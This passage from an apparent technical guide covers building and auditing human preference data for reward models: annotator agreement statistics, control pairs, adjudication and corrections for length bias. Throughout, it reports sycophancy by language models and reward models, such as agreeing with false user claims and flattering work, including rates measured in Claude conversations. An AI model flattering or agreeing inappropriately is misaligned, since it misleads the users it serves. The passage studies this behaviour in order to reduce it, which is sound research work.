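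In the octopus example, the user is right and A is much better. Annotators who have just read several pages about sycophancy may distrust A because it begins with "Yes". B invents a reason to side with the colleague, though it seems balanced. If the user had insisted on "octopi", an answer with A's facts would still be better, but it would have to begin differently.

The hall's color is a matter of taste, so the question about the opposite view doesn't apply. Advice to repaint would be reasonable if the user hated the green, but they love it. A is better because it accepts their preference and answers the question. B's remark about cramped halls isn't necessarily wrong, and it would be relevant if the user had asked how to make the hall feel bigger, but they didn't.

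The challenging answer is the right choice only in the chicken example, so an annotator who always chose it would be wrong about the others. Control pairs should include valid claims and matters of taste as well as false claims. If a team tests only false claims, it may select annotators who enjoy contradicting people.

Flattery often concerns the user's own work, where there may be no single claim to check. Suppose a user asks for comments on a cover letter that gives the wrong name for the company. One answer calls the letter outstanding and wishes the user luck. The other says the example about managing a budget is convincing and points out the wrong name. The second is much better, and its praise is also more useful because it tells the user what to keep. Annotators can ask whether the praise would fit any letter equally well, and give it no credit if it would.

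The guidelines also need examples of personal situations, because an annotator usually can't check what happened. Using an automated classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

If a user writes, "My sister hasn't replied since Monday, so she obviously hates me," a good answer can acknowledge that the silence hurts without agreeing that she hates them. It shouldn't insist that she loves them either, since the message doesn't establish how she feels. When a user expresses a religious belief, annotators can prefer an answer that explains the tradition accurately and respects the user's faith, but they shouldn't mark an answer down for failing to prove or disprove the belief.

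### Words such as "supportive"

A harmless-sounding word in a guideline can bring back the bias the guideline is meant to remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with language models as judges. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. The rubric for supportiveness still rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

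Each value also had a second rubric that put its opposite first. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under each of the 40 rubrics, and a language model scored the answers. After 1,000 steps, they tested the trained models on messages designed to elicit sycophancy.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
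| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Put the opposite of the value first | 36.93% |

The models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often than those trained on its opposite, by 2.95 percentage points on average. The difference had the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing late in training. Emphasising the value added about 2 points compared with the neutral rubric.

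The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, so this isn't an estimate of how much harm such words usually do. When they tried 20 random values, the effects went in both directions. They also used a single small model and an automated judge, so the result can't show how people would interpret the same words.

The experiment resembles human data collection in which a team asks for "supportive" answers and a vendor expands the word into detailed instructions. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that trying to make a model supportive can have unintended side effects. A guideline could replace the word with "Acknowledge the user's difficulty and offer practical help, but don't confirm a claim just because they want it to be true." The team should also read the vendor's version of its instructions before annotators start work.

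Sharma and colleagues tried the opposite kind of instruction on the Claude 2 reward model. Before the model scored any answers, they added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful responses and the assistant agreed. The answers it then selected as the best of many were less sycophantic than those it selected without the exchange.

Instructions like this leave a lot of room for improvement. For the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always recognised the truth could have found a truthful answer among 4,096 attempts about 75% of the time, but the reward model without the added exchange selected one only about 25% of the time. The experiment didn't involve human annotators, so a team still has to run its own version of the randomized test described earlier. The agreement rule should make annotators choose agreeing responses less often when a claim is false, but not when it is valid.

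## Measuring agreement and settling disputes

A team can have several annotators judge the same pairs following the guideline, then compare their choices. If they often disagree, a label depends partly on who gave it. Frequent agreement is harder to interpret, because it can also come from a shared bias.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. Two people tossing coins would reach 50%, so researchers usually report a figure that corrects for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

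$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the two annotators chose independently, each keeping their own rate of choosing each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Plain kappa counts every disagreement alike. Weighted kappa suits graded preferences because it penalises large disagreements more:

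$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

In this formula, o_ij is the share of pairs that the first annotator grades i and the second grades j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty, usually (i − j)². Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same pair, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. Alpha works with any number of annotators per pair and any sensible measure of how far apart two labels are.

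| What the team has | Measure that fits |
|---|---|
| Two annotators choosing between two answers | Cohen's kappa |
| Two annotators giving graded preferences | Weighted kappa, plus plain kappa for which answer won |
| The same number of annotators, three or more, on every pair | Fleiss' kappa, an extension of the same idea |
| Varying numbers of annotators, or missing labels | Krippendorff's alpha |

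Weighted kappa can hide disputes about which answer is better. On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3, quadratic weights give grades of −1 and 1 the same penalty as grades of 1 and 3, which is 4, although only −1 and 1 favour different answers. Suppose two annotators both grade 30 pairs −3 and another 30 pairs 3. They disagree about the winner in the remaining 40, where each annotator grades 20 pairs −1 and 20 pairs 1. Their weighted kappa is 0.86, but they agree on the winner in only 60% of pairs, and their plain kappa for the winner is 0.20. If the reward model trains only on which answer won, plain kappa matters more.

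### How coding changes kappa

Kappa also depends on how the team codes the choices. For example, two annotators might judge 100 pairs, each choosing the longer answer in 80, and agree with each other on 80.

| | Second annotator chooses longer | Second annotator chooses shorter |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator chooses longer | 70 | 10 |
| First annotator chooses shorter | 10 | 10 |

If the team codes each choice as "longer" or "shorter", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. If the team stores the two answers in random order and codes each choice as "first" or "second", each annotator picks "first" about half the time. Chance agreement is then 0.50, and kappa is 0.60. (The codes have to refer to the stored order, because annotators see the answers in different orders on their screens.)

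Both figures are valid. Coding by length treats the annotators' shared preference for longer answers as chance agreement, while coding by order counts it as agreement beyond chance. Two people who independently picked the longer answer 80% of the time, without reading either one, would have a kappa of 0 by length and 0.36 by order. A team can calculate both figures to see how much of its agreement comes from length. Some of that agreement may be justified, since the longer answer is often better.

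When one label is rare, kappa can be close to zero even if annotators almost always agree. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants apply a user's remembered preferences only where they fit. Two annotators checked 400 of its situations and agreed 97.75% of the time on whether the request was natural and answerable, but their kappa was −0.010.

One annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. Because they rejected so few, they would agree 97.77% of the time by chance. The same two annotators also judged whether the preference applied, which it did in about half the situations. On that question, their 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985.

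Some labels in preference data are rare, such as a checkbox for false premises. Some researchers report agreement on these labels with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends less than kappa on how common a label is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to a question about completeness 11.8% of the time. Kappa for the question was 0.411, and AC1 was 0.846.

By those figures, annotators agreed about 88% of the time, but when one said yes, a second did so only about 48% of the time. For a rare fault, the 48% figure is the easiest to interpret because it measures agreement on the cases the team is looking for.

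### Published figures

Nvidia and other researchers have published weighted kappas from 0.268 to 0.890 for human judgments of answers. All the figures in this table use squared penalties.

| Dataset | What annotators' labels measured | What the researchers removed first | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, early | Helpfulness of one answer | Nothing reported | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, after review | Helpfulness of one answer | Ratings far from the others, annotators who often disagreed | 0.706 |
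| HelpSteer2, final | Helpfulness of one answer | Also the 10% of samples with ratings more than 2 points apart | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2, all ratings | Difference in helpfulness between two answers | Nothing | 0.389 |
| MultiPref | Graded preference | Nothing | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preference | Outlying grades, then samples still more than 2 points apart | 0.890 |

The two unfiltered figures come from *Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. For HelpSteer2, they subtracted one answer's rating from the other's. The difference includes the errors in both ratings, which tends to lower agreement even if the filtering stays the same. Wang and colleagues and their vendor had discarded about half of the annotations before HelpSteer2 was published.

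Filtering can produce a high kappa even from random labels. Suppose three annotators each pick one of HelpSteer3's six grades at random, and the team drops every response pair with grades more than 2 points apart. Of the 216 possible combinations of grades, 60 remain. The weighted kappa for those 60 is 0.83, and any two annotators agree on the winner 93% of the time.

HelpSteer3's annotators did better than random. A reward model trained on their labels reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a difficult test of reward models. But when researchers drop pairs before calculating kappa, the result means little unless they also report how many they dropped.

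Even without filters, these collections couldn't be ranked by quality from their agreement rates. Annotators agree more easily when a pair compares a strong model with a weak one than when both answers come from the same model. The annotators also differ. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref has four labels for each pair, two from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowd workers. Selection and feedback can also raise agreement, as they may have done in the vaccine-message study.

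*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had people judge existing preference pairs again, and the new choices matched the original ones 59% of the time. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement with their own annotators. With answers in random order, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.18 and 0.26, so a kappa of 0.30 on close, unfiltered pairs isn't necessarily a bad result for a new team.

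### A bias that all annotators share

Measures of agreement cannot show whether annotators are right. In one example, each pair has a correct answer and a confidently stated wrong one, and the team records each choice by its position in a random order.

| How annotators choose | Raw agreement | Kappa | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is right 80% of the time, independently | 68% | 0.36 | 80% |
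| Each is wrong 80% of the time, independently | 68% | 0.36 | 20% |
| All always pick the confident error | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |

The first two groups have the same agreement, and the worst group has a perfect score. Adding annotators doesn't solve this. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grades was 0.571, while the reliability of averages over several annotators was 0.802. Averages are more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out, but an error that everyone makes stays in the average.

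Removing annotators who disagree with their colleagues can make a shared bias worse. Suppose nine annotators always choose the confidently wrong response, while a tenth checks the facts and chooses the correct one. Two annotators picked at random agree 80% of the time. If the team removes the tenth for disagreeing most often, agreement rises to 100%, but none of the remaining annotators check the facts.

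Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators could come to share a bias through sustained stress, for instance from prompts about abuse or self-harm. Stressed annotators may prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings. If a share f of judgments comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall rate of choosing these answers rises by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points.

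Collecting more labels wouldn't reduce this shift, even if the annotators were independent. The shift would also barely change agreement. If two answers are otherwise equal, raising the share of annotators who prefer one of them from 50% to 53% raises agreement from 50% to 50.2%.

Shared working conditions could also make annotators' errors correlated, so that their labels carry less information than labels from the same number of independent annotators. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

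All of this is a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among annotators who compare answers. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after controlling for changes in topics, models and rules.

### Control pairs for each fault

To detect a bias that annotators share, a team needs a standard that doesn't come from their choices. Coyne lists agreement with designers' "gold label" annotations as an alternative to agreement between annotators. Control pairs also provide an independent standard, for one fault at a time.

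Like length, the other faults need one kind of pair to test for the bias and another to test for overcorrection.

| Fault | Biased annotators fail | Overcorrecting annotators fail |
|---|---|---|
| Length bias | Original against padded copy | Original against copy with needed facts removed |
| Confident error | Hedged and right against confident and wrong | Confident and right against hedged and wrong |
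| Sycophancy | Correction of a false claim against endorsement | Confirmation of a true claim against an invented objection |

The easiest way to build a control pair is to start from a real prompt and a real answer, then change one thing. Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. One answer is "Light from the Sun takes exactly 12 minutes to reach Earth." The other is "I think sunlight takes about 8 minutes to reach the Earth." Both have 11 words, so annotators can't choose between them by length. The correct figure is a little over eight minutes. A second person should check that figure in a source and look for other differences that might justify choosing the wrong answer.

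The test items should vary in difficulty. Annotators may catch a confident error about how long sunlight takes to reach Earth but accept an equally confident one about a tax deadline. A set made only of famous facts would test their general knowledge but give little evidence of whether they look things up.

Annotators should know that some pairs are checks, but they shouldn't be able to tell which. These control pairs should therefore match ordinary pairs in layout, topics and range of lengths, and appear at random points in the queue. A team should retire any control pair that annotators have discussed in a shared chat. It should use a separate set for training, because giving feedback on a control pair reveals that it is a check. It should also leave control pairs out of its agreement figures, since their obvious contrasts could raise those figures.

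The score should separate the two kinds of mistake. In the next table, both teams get 82% of their length controls right, assuming equal numbers of each kind.

| | Wrong on padded pairs | Wrong on truncated pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 30% | 6% | 24 points towards length |
| Team B | 18% | 18% | None |

Team A has a length bias, and Team B is careless or confused. These problems need different remedies, but a single accuracy figure wouldn't distinguish them.

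If 20 annotators each judge 400 pairs a month and 5% of these are control pairs, the team gets 400 control judgments, or about 67 for each of the six kinds of control pair. At an error rate of 30%, the margin of error for each kind is roughly 11 percentage points. The sample is big enough to detect a large bias in the group but far too small to judge an individual. If the whole group fails one kind of pair, replacing a few people won't help, and the team should look at its guideline, its time limits and the annotators' access to sources.

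Control pairs can only detect faults the team has thought of. Annotators may also find an isolated fault easier to spot than the same fault in an ordinary answer, so a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one.

### How to adjudicate

In adjudication, another person, usually with more expertise, decides the pairs on which annotators disagree. HelpSteer2 instead recruits two more annotators and keeps the three closest ratings, which adds votes but not expertise. This method also discards an outlying rating even if the annotator who gave it was the only one to notice a mistake.

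A team should send a pair to adjudication when annotators choose opposite answers, when one marks a claim "cannot verify", or when an error could cause serious harm. It should also send a random sample of unanimous pairs, because adjudicating only disputes would miss the mistakes that every annotator made.

The adjudicator should not be one of the original annotators. Someone who knows the subject and has time to check should settle disputes about facts, and the person responsible for the guideline should settle disputes about a rule. At first, the adjudicator should see only the prompt and the two answers, with the answers in a new random order. Koo and colleagues found that annotators lean towards an answer when told that most people prefer it, and seeing earlier votes could influence the adjudicator in the same way.

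After choosing an answer and writing a reason, the adjudicator can read the annotators' reasons and change the decision. The software should keep both versions of the decision and the original votes. Agreement should be calculated from judgments made before adjudication, as Lu and colleagues did, because adjudication removes the disagreements being measured.

The closest published test of such a procedure comes from a different task. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label for each of 500 items and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with names removed, and marked whether each made sense.

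The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it. By this test, 37.6% of the items had at least one error. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed these errors, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that a majority of the other annotators accepted. As with HelpSteer3, part of any such rise comes from dropping labels. Removing the errors still left many disagreements, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item.

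The text of one item said that a newspaper's price for inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. One annotator thought this contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5, then withdrew the label a month later. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the explanation for the label, so a vote would have kept it even though the annotator who chose it considered it wrong.

A team could use the same method for preference pairs by asking annotators to reconsider anonymous reasons. The method takes a lot of time, though. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item across all four people. It makes sense to reserve it for disputes that a single adjudicator can't settle.

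### Error, unclear rule or difference of taste

The adjudicator's reason should identify the kind of dispute, because each kind calls for a different response. These examples are invented.

| Dispute | Kind | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks when Norway's union with Sweden ended. Two annotators choose a fluent answer that says 1814, and one chooses an answer that says 1905. | Error | Overrule the majority, since 1905 is correct. Use the pair in training. |
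| A user asks for "a few" names for a bakery. One answer lists 5 and the other 20. The guideline has no rule for vague quantities. | Unclear rule | Add a ruling to the guideline and relabel similar pairs. |
| A user asks for a birthday poem for a friend. One poem is funny and the other tender. | Difference of taste | Keep every vote and don't name a winner. |

Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. By their definition, annotators disagreed on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Disagreement on one pair could have several causes, so the percentages below overlap.

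| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects annotators' individual preferences rather than their errors. But they inferred the causes from the answers without interviewing the annotators, and their own classifications agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

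The largest category is also ambiguous. If one annotator prefers a 350-word answer and another prefers a 50-word one, they may want different amounts of detail, or one may be rewarding padding. A length rule can settle their disagreement if annotators act for the designers, in Coyne's terms, but both votes may be valid if they represent the public.

A team can distinguish a stable preference from a careless choice by showing annotators the same pair again some weeks later. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated questions to measure each annotator's consistency, but used only five. Someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time has a 33% chance of matching on all five, so a longer set is safer. Repetition can't detect an annotator who consistently misreads a word such as "helpful", so the team also needs the written reasons.

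The team should keep real differences of taste in the labels because a majority vote turns them into false certainty. If two annotators prefer the funny poem and one prefers the tender one, a majority label trains the reward model as if the funny poem were better. Keeping all three votes gives a target of 67% for the funny poem. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more broadly that combining valid disagreements determines which interpretations remain available to the learning system. With majority labels, a preference held by a third of users could disappear entirely.

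Keeping each annotator's vote may not be enough by itself to make a reward model reflect disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings and found that its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 where they had clear but opposite preferences. Reward models trained on all the individual labels still scored divided pairs much like agreed ones.

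Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at separating the pairs annotators disagreed on from the pairs they agreed on. The researchers' measure of this, on which guessing scores 0.5 and the maximum is 1, rose by 0.16. A team that uses an ordinary reward model can leave disputes over taste out of training but keep them in the dataset for later use.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

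Dropping annotators who contradict themselves can also change the result, although it seems safer than dropping those who contradict others. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They counted a person as inconsistent when the person's ratings of two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

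The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't random noise that cancels out.

This may be partly due to the measure. If someone rates every prompt above 85, no two of their ratings can be 15 points apart, so harsh annotators look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Some of the similar prompts also differed in ways that justified different ratings.

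The annotators rated single prompts rather than choosing between answers, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Still, the finding is a reason for teams to calculate their labels with and without the annotators they plan to remove, and to read a sample of the pairs whose labels change.

Some inconsistent answers don't reflect any preference. In another dataset, one person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. That exchange gives annotators little to judge. A team can avoid collecting such labels by leaving out such prompts or by letting annotators mark a tie.

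### One judgment per pair or three

A team with money for 30,000 judgments can label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. Three votes make each label more accurate, but the reward model trains on a third as many pairs. If each annotator is right with probability q, independently of the others, n labels are worth very roughly n(2q − 1)² perfect ones. The last two columns apply this formula to single votes and to majority votes.

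| One annotator is right | Majority of three is right | 30,000 pairs judged once | 10,000 pairs judged three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 1,200 | 880 |
| 75% | 84% | 7,500 | 4,700 |
| 90% | 97% | 19,200 | 8,900 |

Single judgments do better in every row. The middle row is realistic for close pairs, since two annotators who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs, near the 63% reported for the older dataset.

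Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) found the same result with other kinds of labels. In *Clean or Annotate*, they trained three models on four language tasks, such as detecting offensive text, with a budget of 12,000 labels. Labelling 12,000 examples once always beat labelling 4,000 examples three times. For offensive text, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with triple labels. For a task like the one in VariErr, the averages were 58.7 and 56.9.

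They also tried a mixed design. After labelling 10,000 examples once, they used a model trained on those labels to find the 1,000 examples whose labels looked most likely to be wrong, and collected two more labels for each. The best version scored 81.6 and 59.1 on the same two tasks, slightly more than single labels alone.

This method is riskier when annotators share a bias. If most of them reward confident errors, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the labels it scores as least likely may come from the few annotators who checked the facts. Two extra votes from their colleagues would then overturn correct labels. An adjudicator with access to sources should review suspicious pairs instead.

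Adding preference pairs doesn't help if their labels carry too little information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports almost no improvement from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set, while curated pairs produced steady gains. The pairs came from a large mixture of data, so the result doesn't show what happens when trained annotators judge each pair once.

HelpSteer2 provides similar evidence. A reward model trained on its roughly 10,000 pairs, each judged by at least three annotators, scored 88.8% on RewardBench, another public test. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on the much larger HH-RLHF. HelpSteer2 also had newer answers and stricter quality control, so the extra judgments may not explain the higher score. There appears to be no published comparison of the two designs on human preference pairs with the same budget.

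Majority voting can also strengthen a shared bias, as in the earlier example of position bias. Teams still need repeated judgments to measure agreement, find disputes and build a reliable test set. For training, a team can combine the designs. It could label 24,000 pairs once, then buy two more judgments for each of a random 2,000 pairs and each of another 1,000 that involve serious risks or claims that annotators found hard to verify. That also comes to 30,000 judgments. The random 2,000 would let the team estimate raw agreement to within about 2 points, and they would include the unanimous pairs that an adjudicator needs to sample. Adjudication requires a separate budget because an expert's time costs more than another vote.

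## Auditing the labels and the model trained on them

Labels can still favour longer, more confident or more agreeable responses after a team has trained its annotators and settled their disputes. An audit estimates the strength of these preferences, then tests whether the reward model and the trained language model have learned them.

### A regression on the finished labels

Sharma and colleagues predicted crowd workers' choices from 23 differences between two answers. To audit for length bias, confident error and sycophancy, a team can use a shorter version of their regression:

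$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(b_0 + b_L\,\Delta L + b_C\,\Delta C + b_S\,\Delta S + b_Q\,\Delta Q\big)$$

A is the answer the annotator saw first, so the constant b₀ accounts for any position bias. ΔL is A's length minus B's, in hundreds of words, and the other terms are the differences in expressed confidence, agreement with the user and quality. People who haven't seen the annotators' choices should rate confidence and agreement, and experts with time to check facts should rate quality. The team needs these ratings only for a random sample of pairs.

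Suppose b_L is 0.3 per 100 words, and two answers differ only in length. If one is 200 words longer, the log-odds of choosing it are 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so annotators choose it σ(0.6) = 65% of the time. If it is 100 words longer, they choose it 57% of the time. If one point of quality has a coefficient of 0.9, 300 extra words offset a one-point deficit in quality.

With 2,000 independent pairs and length differences that have a standard deviation of 100 words, the 95% margin of error on b_L is at least about 0.09. The true win rate for 200 extra words could then be anywhere from about 60% to 69%. The margin widens if longer answers also tend to be better, because fewer pairs separate length from quality.

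The audit needs separate coefficients for agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones, and for confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones. With a single coefficient for agreement, annotators who reward agreement on true claims and penalise it on false ones could look the same as annotators who ignore it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for agreeable answers when the user seemed closed to disagreement, so the audit should also record how open to disagreement the user seems.

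### What can distort the estimates

The most damaging mistake is to take the quality ratings from the same annotators who made the choices. An annotator who prefers long answers will probably also rate them higher. Suppose annotators choose according to Q + 0.3L, where Q is true quality and L is length, and rate quality by the same formula. Their ratings then fully explain their choices, so length gets a coefficient of zero even though the labels are biased.

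Independent ratings can cause the opposite error if they are noisy. Suppose length has no effect on choices but correlates at 0.5 with true quality, and half the variation in the ratings is noise. In a linear approximation, length will get a coefficient about 29% as large as quality's true effect, with both measured per standard deviation. Averaging two experts' ratings lowers the figure to 20%.

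Length can also be a proxy for content that the ratings miss. In *JudgmentBench*, the better piece of legal work was almost always the longer one, so no regression on those labels could have separated the effect of length from the effect of quality. The team should read some of the pairs with the largest length differences and check what the extra text adds before calling a length coefficient a bias.

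A single length coefficient gives every extra 100 words the same effect. Zhao and colleagues found that reward models' scores rose almost linearly with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. If annotators behave similarly, a single coefficient will exaggerate the appeal of an 800-word answer over a 600-word one. Fitting separate coefficients for short and long answers avoids this.

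Leaving one fault out of a regression can distort the estimates for the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. If annotators like both length and agreement, and agreeing answers are shorter, a regression that omits agreement will underestimate the length bias. The link between endorsement and shorter answers may not hold elsewhere. It depends on a language model's judgment of which answers endorsed the user, and it disappeared when the researchers instead used the verdicts the models gave in response to a separate question.

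### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's style control uses the same kind of regression to adjust its rankings. Arena estimates each model's strength from users' votes with the Bradley–Terry model, and style control adds terms for differences in length and formatting to the same fit. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes and always writes 100 words more. If those extra words add 0.3 to the log-odds of winning, X's lead falls from 0.405, the log-odds of a 60% win rate, to 0.105, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

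Lamparth and colleagues report that controlling for length substantially reorders Arena's rankings, and that length is a dominant style factor in the votes. But this regression has no independent rating of each answer's quality, so it uses a model's overall strength as a proxy. If a model writes longer answers only to prompts that need them, style control will attribute part of its advantage to length. The adjustment is useful for checking whether a ranking depends on style, but its coefficients don't fully separate users' bias from real differences in quality.

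### Testing the reward model with rewritten answers

A team can test a reward model more directly by scoring two versions of an answer that differ in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that both would carry the side effects of rewriting.

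They made 100 pairs for each feature, collected three human judgments per pair and tested four open reward models trained on the same preference data. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

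The reward models' strongest preference was for structured answers, which they chose 89.5% of the time. People liked structure about as much, so a strong preference for a feature doesn't by itself show that a reward model disagrees with human judgment. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

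Some of the reward models' preferences may come from the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list format, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, yet the reward models liked jargon far more than people did. Training may have amplified a small tilt in the labels, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test this by training reward models with and without the tilt.

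The human majorities are an unreliable standard for some features. The researchers report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Their figures imply that, excluding ties and three-way splits, the three annotators were unanimous on 57% of vagueness pairs but only 22% of sycophancy pairs and 16% of length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the comparison isn't exact because annotators could also vote for a tie. The reward models' 40.6% disagreement with people about sycophancy may therefore mostly reflect the lack of a clear human preference.

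The majority human label is the wrong standard for judging a reward model if most annotators share the fault being audited. A team can instead write extra control pairs like those it uses for annotators, keep them out of training, and count how often the reward model scores the faulty answer higher.

### Adding counter-examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with more training data. They took existing pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had a language model add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the same, so the new pair trained the reward model on an example in which the long or jargon-filled answer was rejected. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

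| Feature | Change in how often reward models choose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

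The counter-examples clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. They reduced the reward models' preference for length, but didn't clearly make individual choices match people's more often. For structure and sycophancy, the researchers attribute the small increases in disagreement to overcorrection, since the reward models had favored these features no more than people did. However, the intervals are too wide to show whether disagreement rose. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

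These results suggest measuring a bias before correcting it. The sycophancy prompts contained opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so the results don't show whether counter-examples can stop a reward model from rewarding agreement with false claims.

### Repairs after collection

An early fix for length bias was to balance the training data by length. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, sorted preference pairs into buckets by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each bucket, they balanced the number of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer with the number in which it was shorter. They note that narrower buckets remove more of the bias.

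Suppose a bucket has 6,000 pairs in which the longer answer won and 4,000 in which the shorter one did. Dropping 2,000 of the first group balances the bucket but leaves only 8,000 pairs. Reweighting balances it by giving each of the 6,000 pairs a weight of 2/3. This keeps every prompt, and the weighted data are about as informative as 9,600 equally weighted pairs.

Hou and colleagues didn't compare reward models trained with and without balancing, so the effect of balancing is unknown. Their 32-billion-parameter model's answers still grew from an average of 306 tokens to 380 after PPO and 411 after DPO. The smaller model's answers became slightly shorter with PPO but much longer with DPO.

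Balancing can also remove a justified preference for longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues in which balancing lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

A fitted correction for length bias changes the reward model without changing the data. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, and trained the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that network's predictions. They alternated between training the two models every eight steps. The corrected reward model was more accurate on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and less accurate on pairs where they preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

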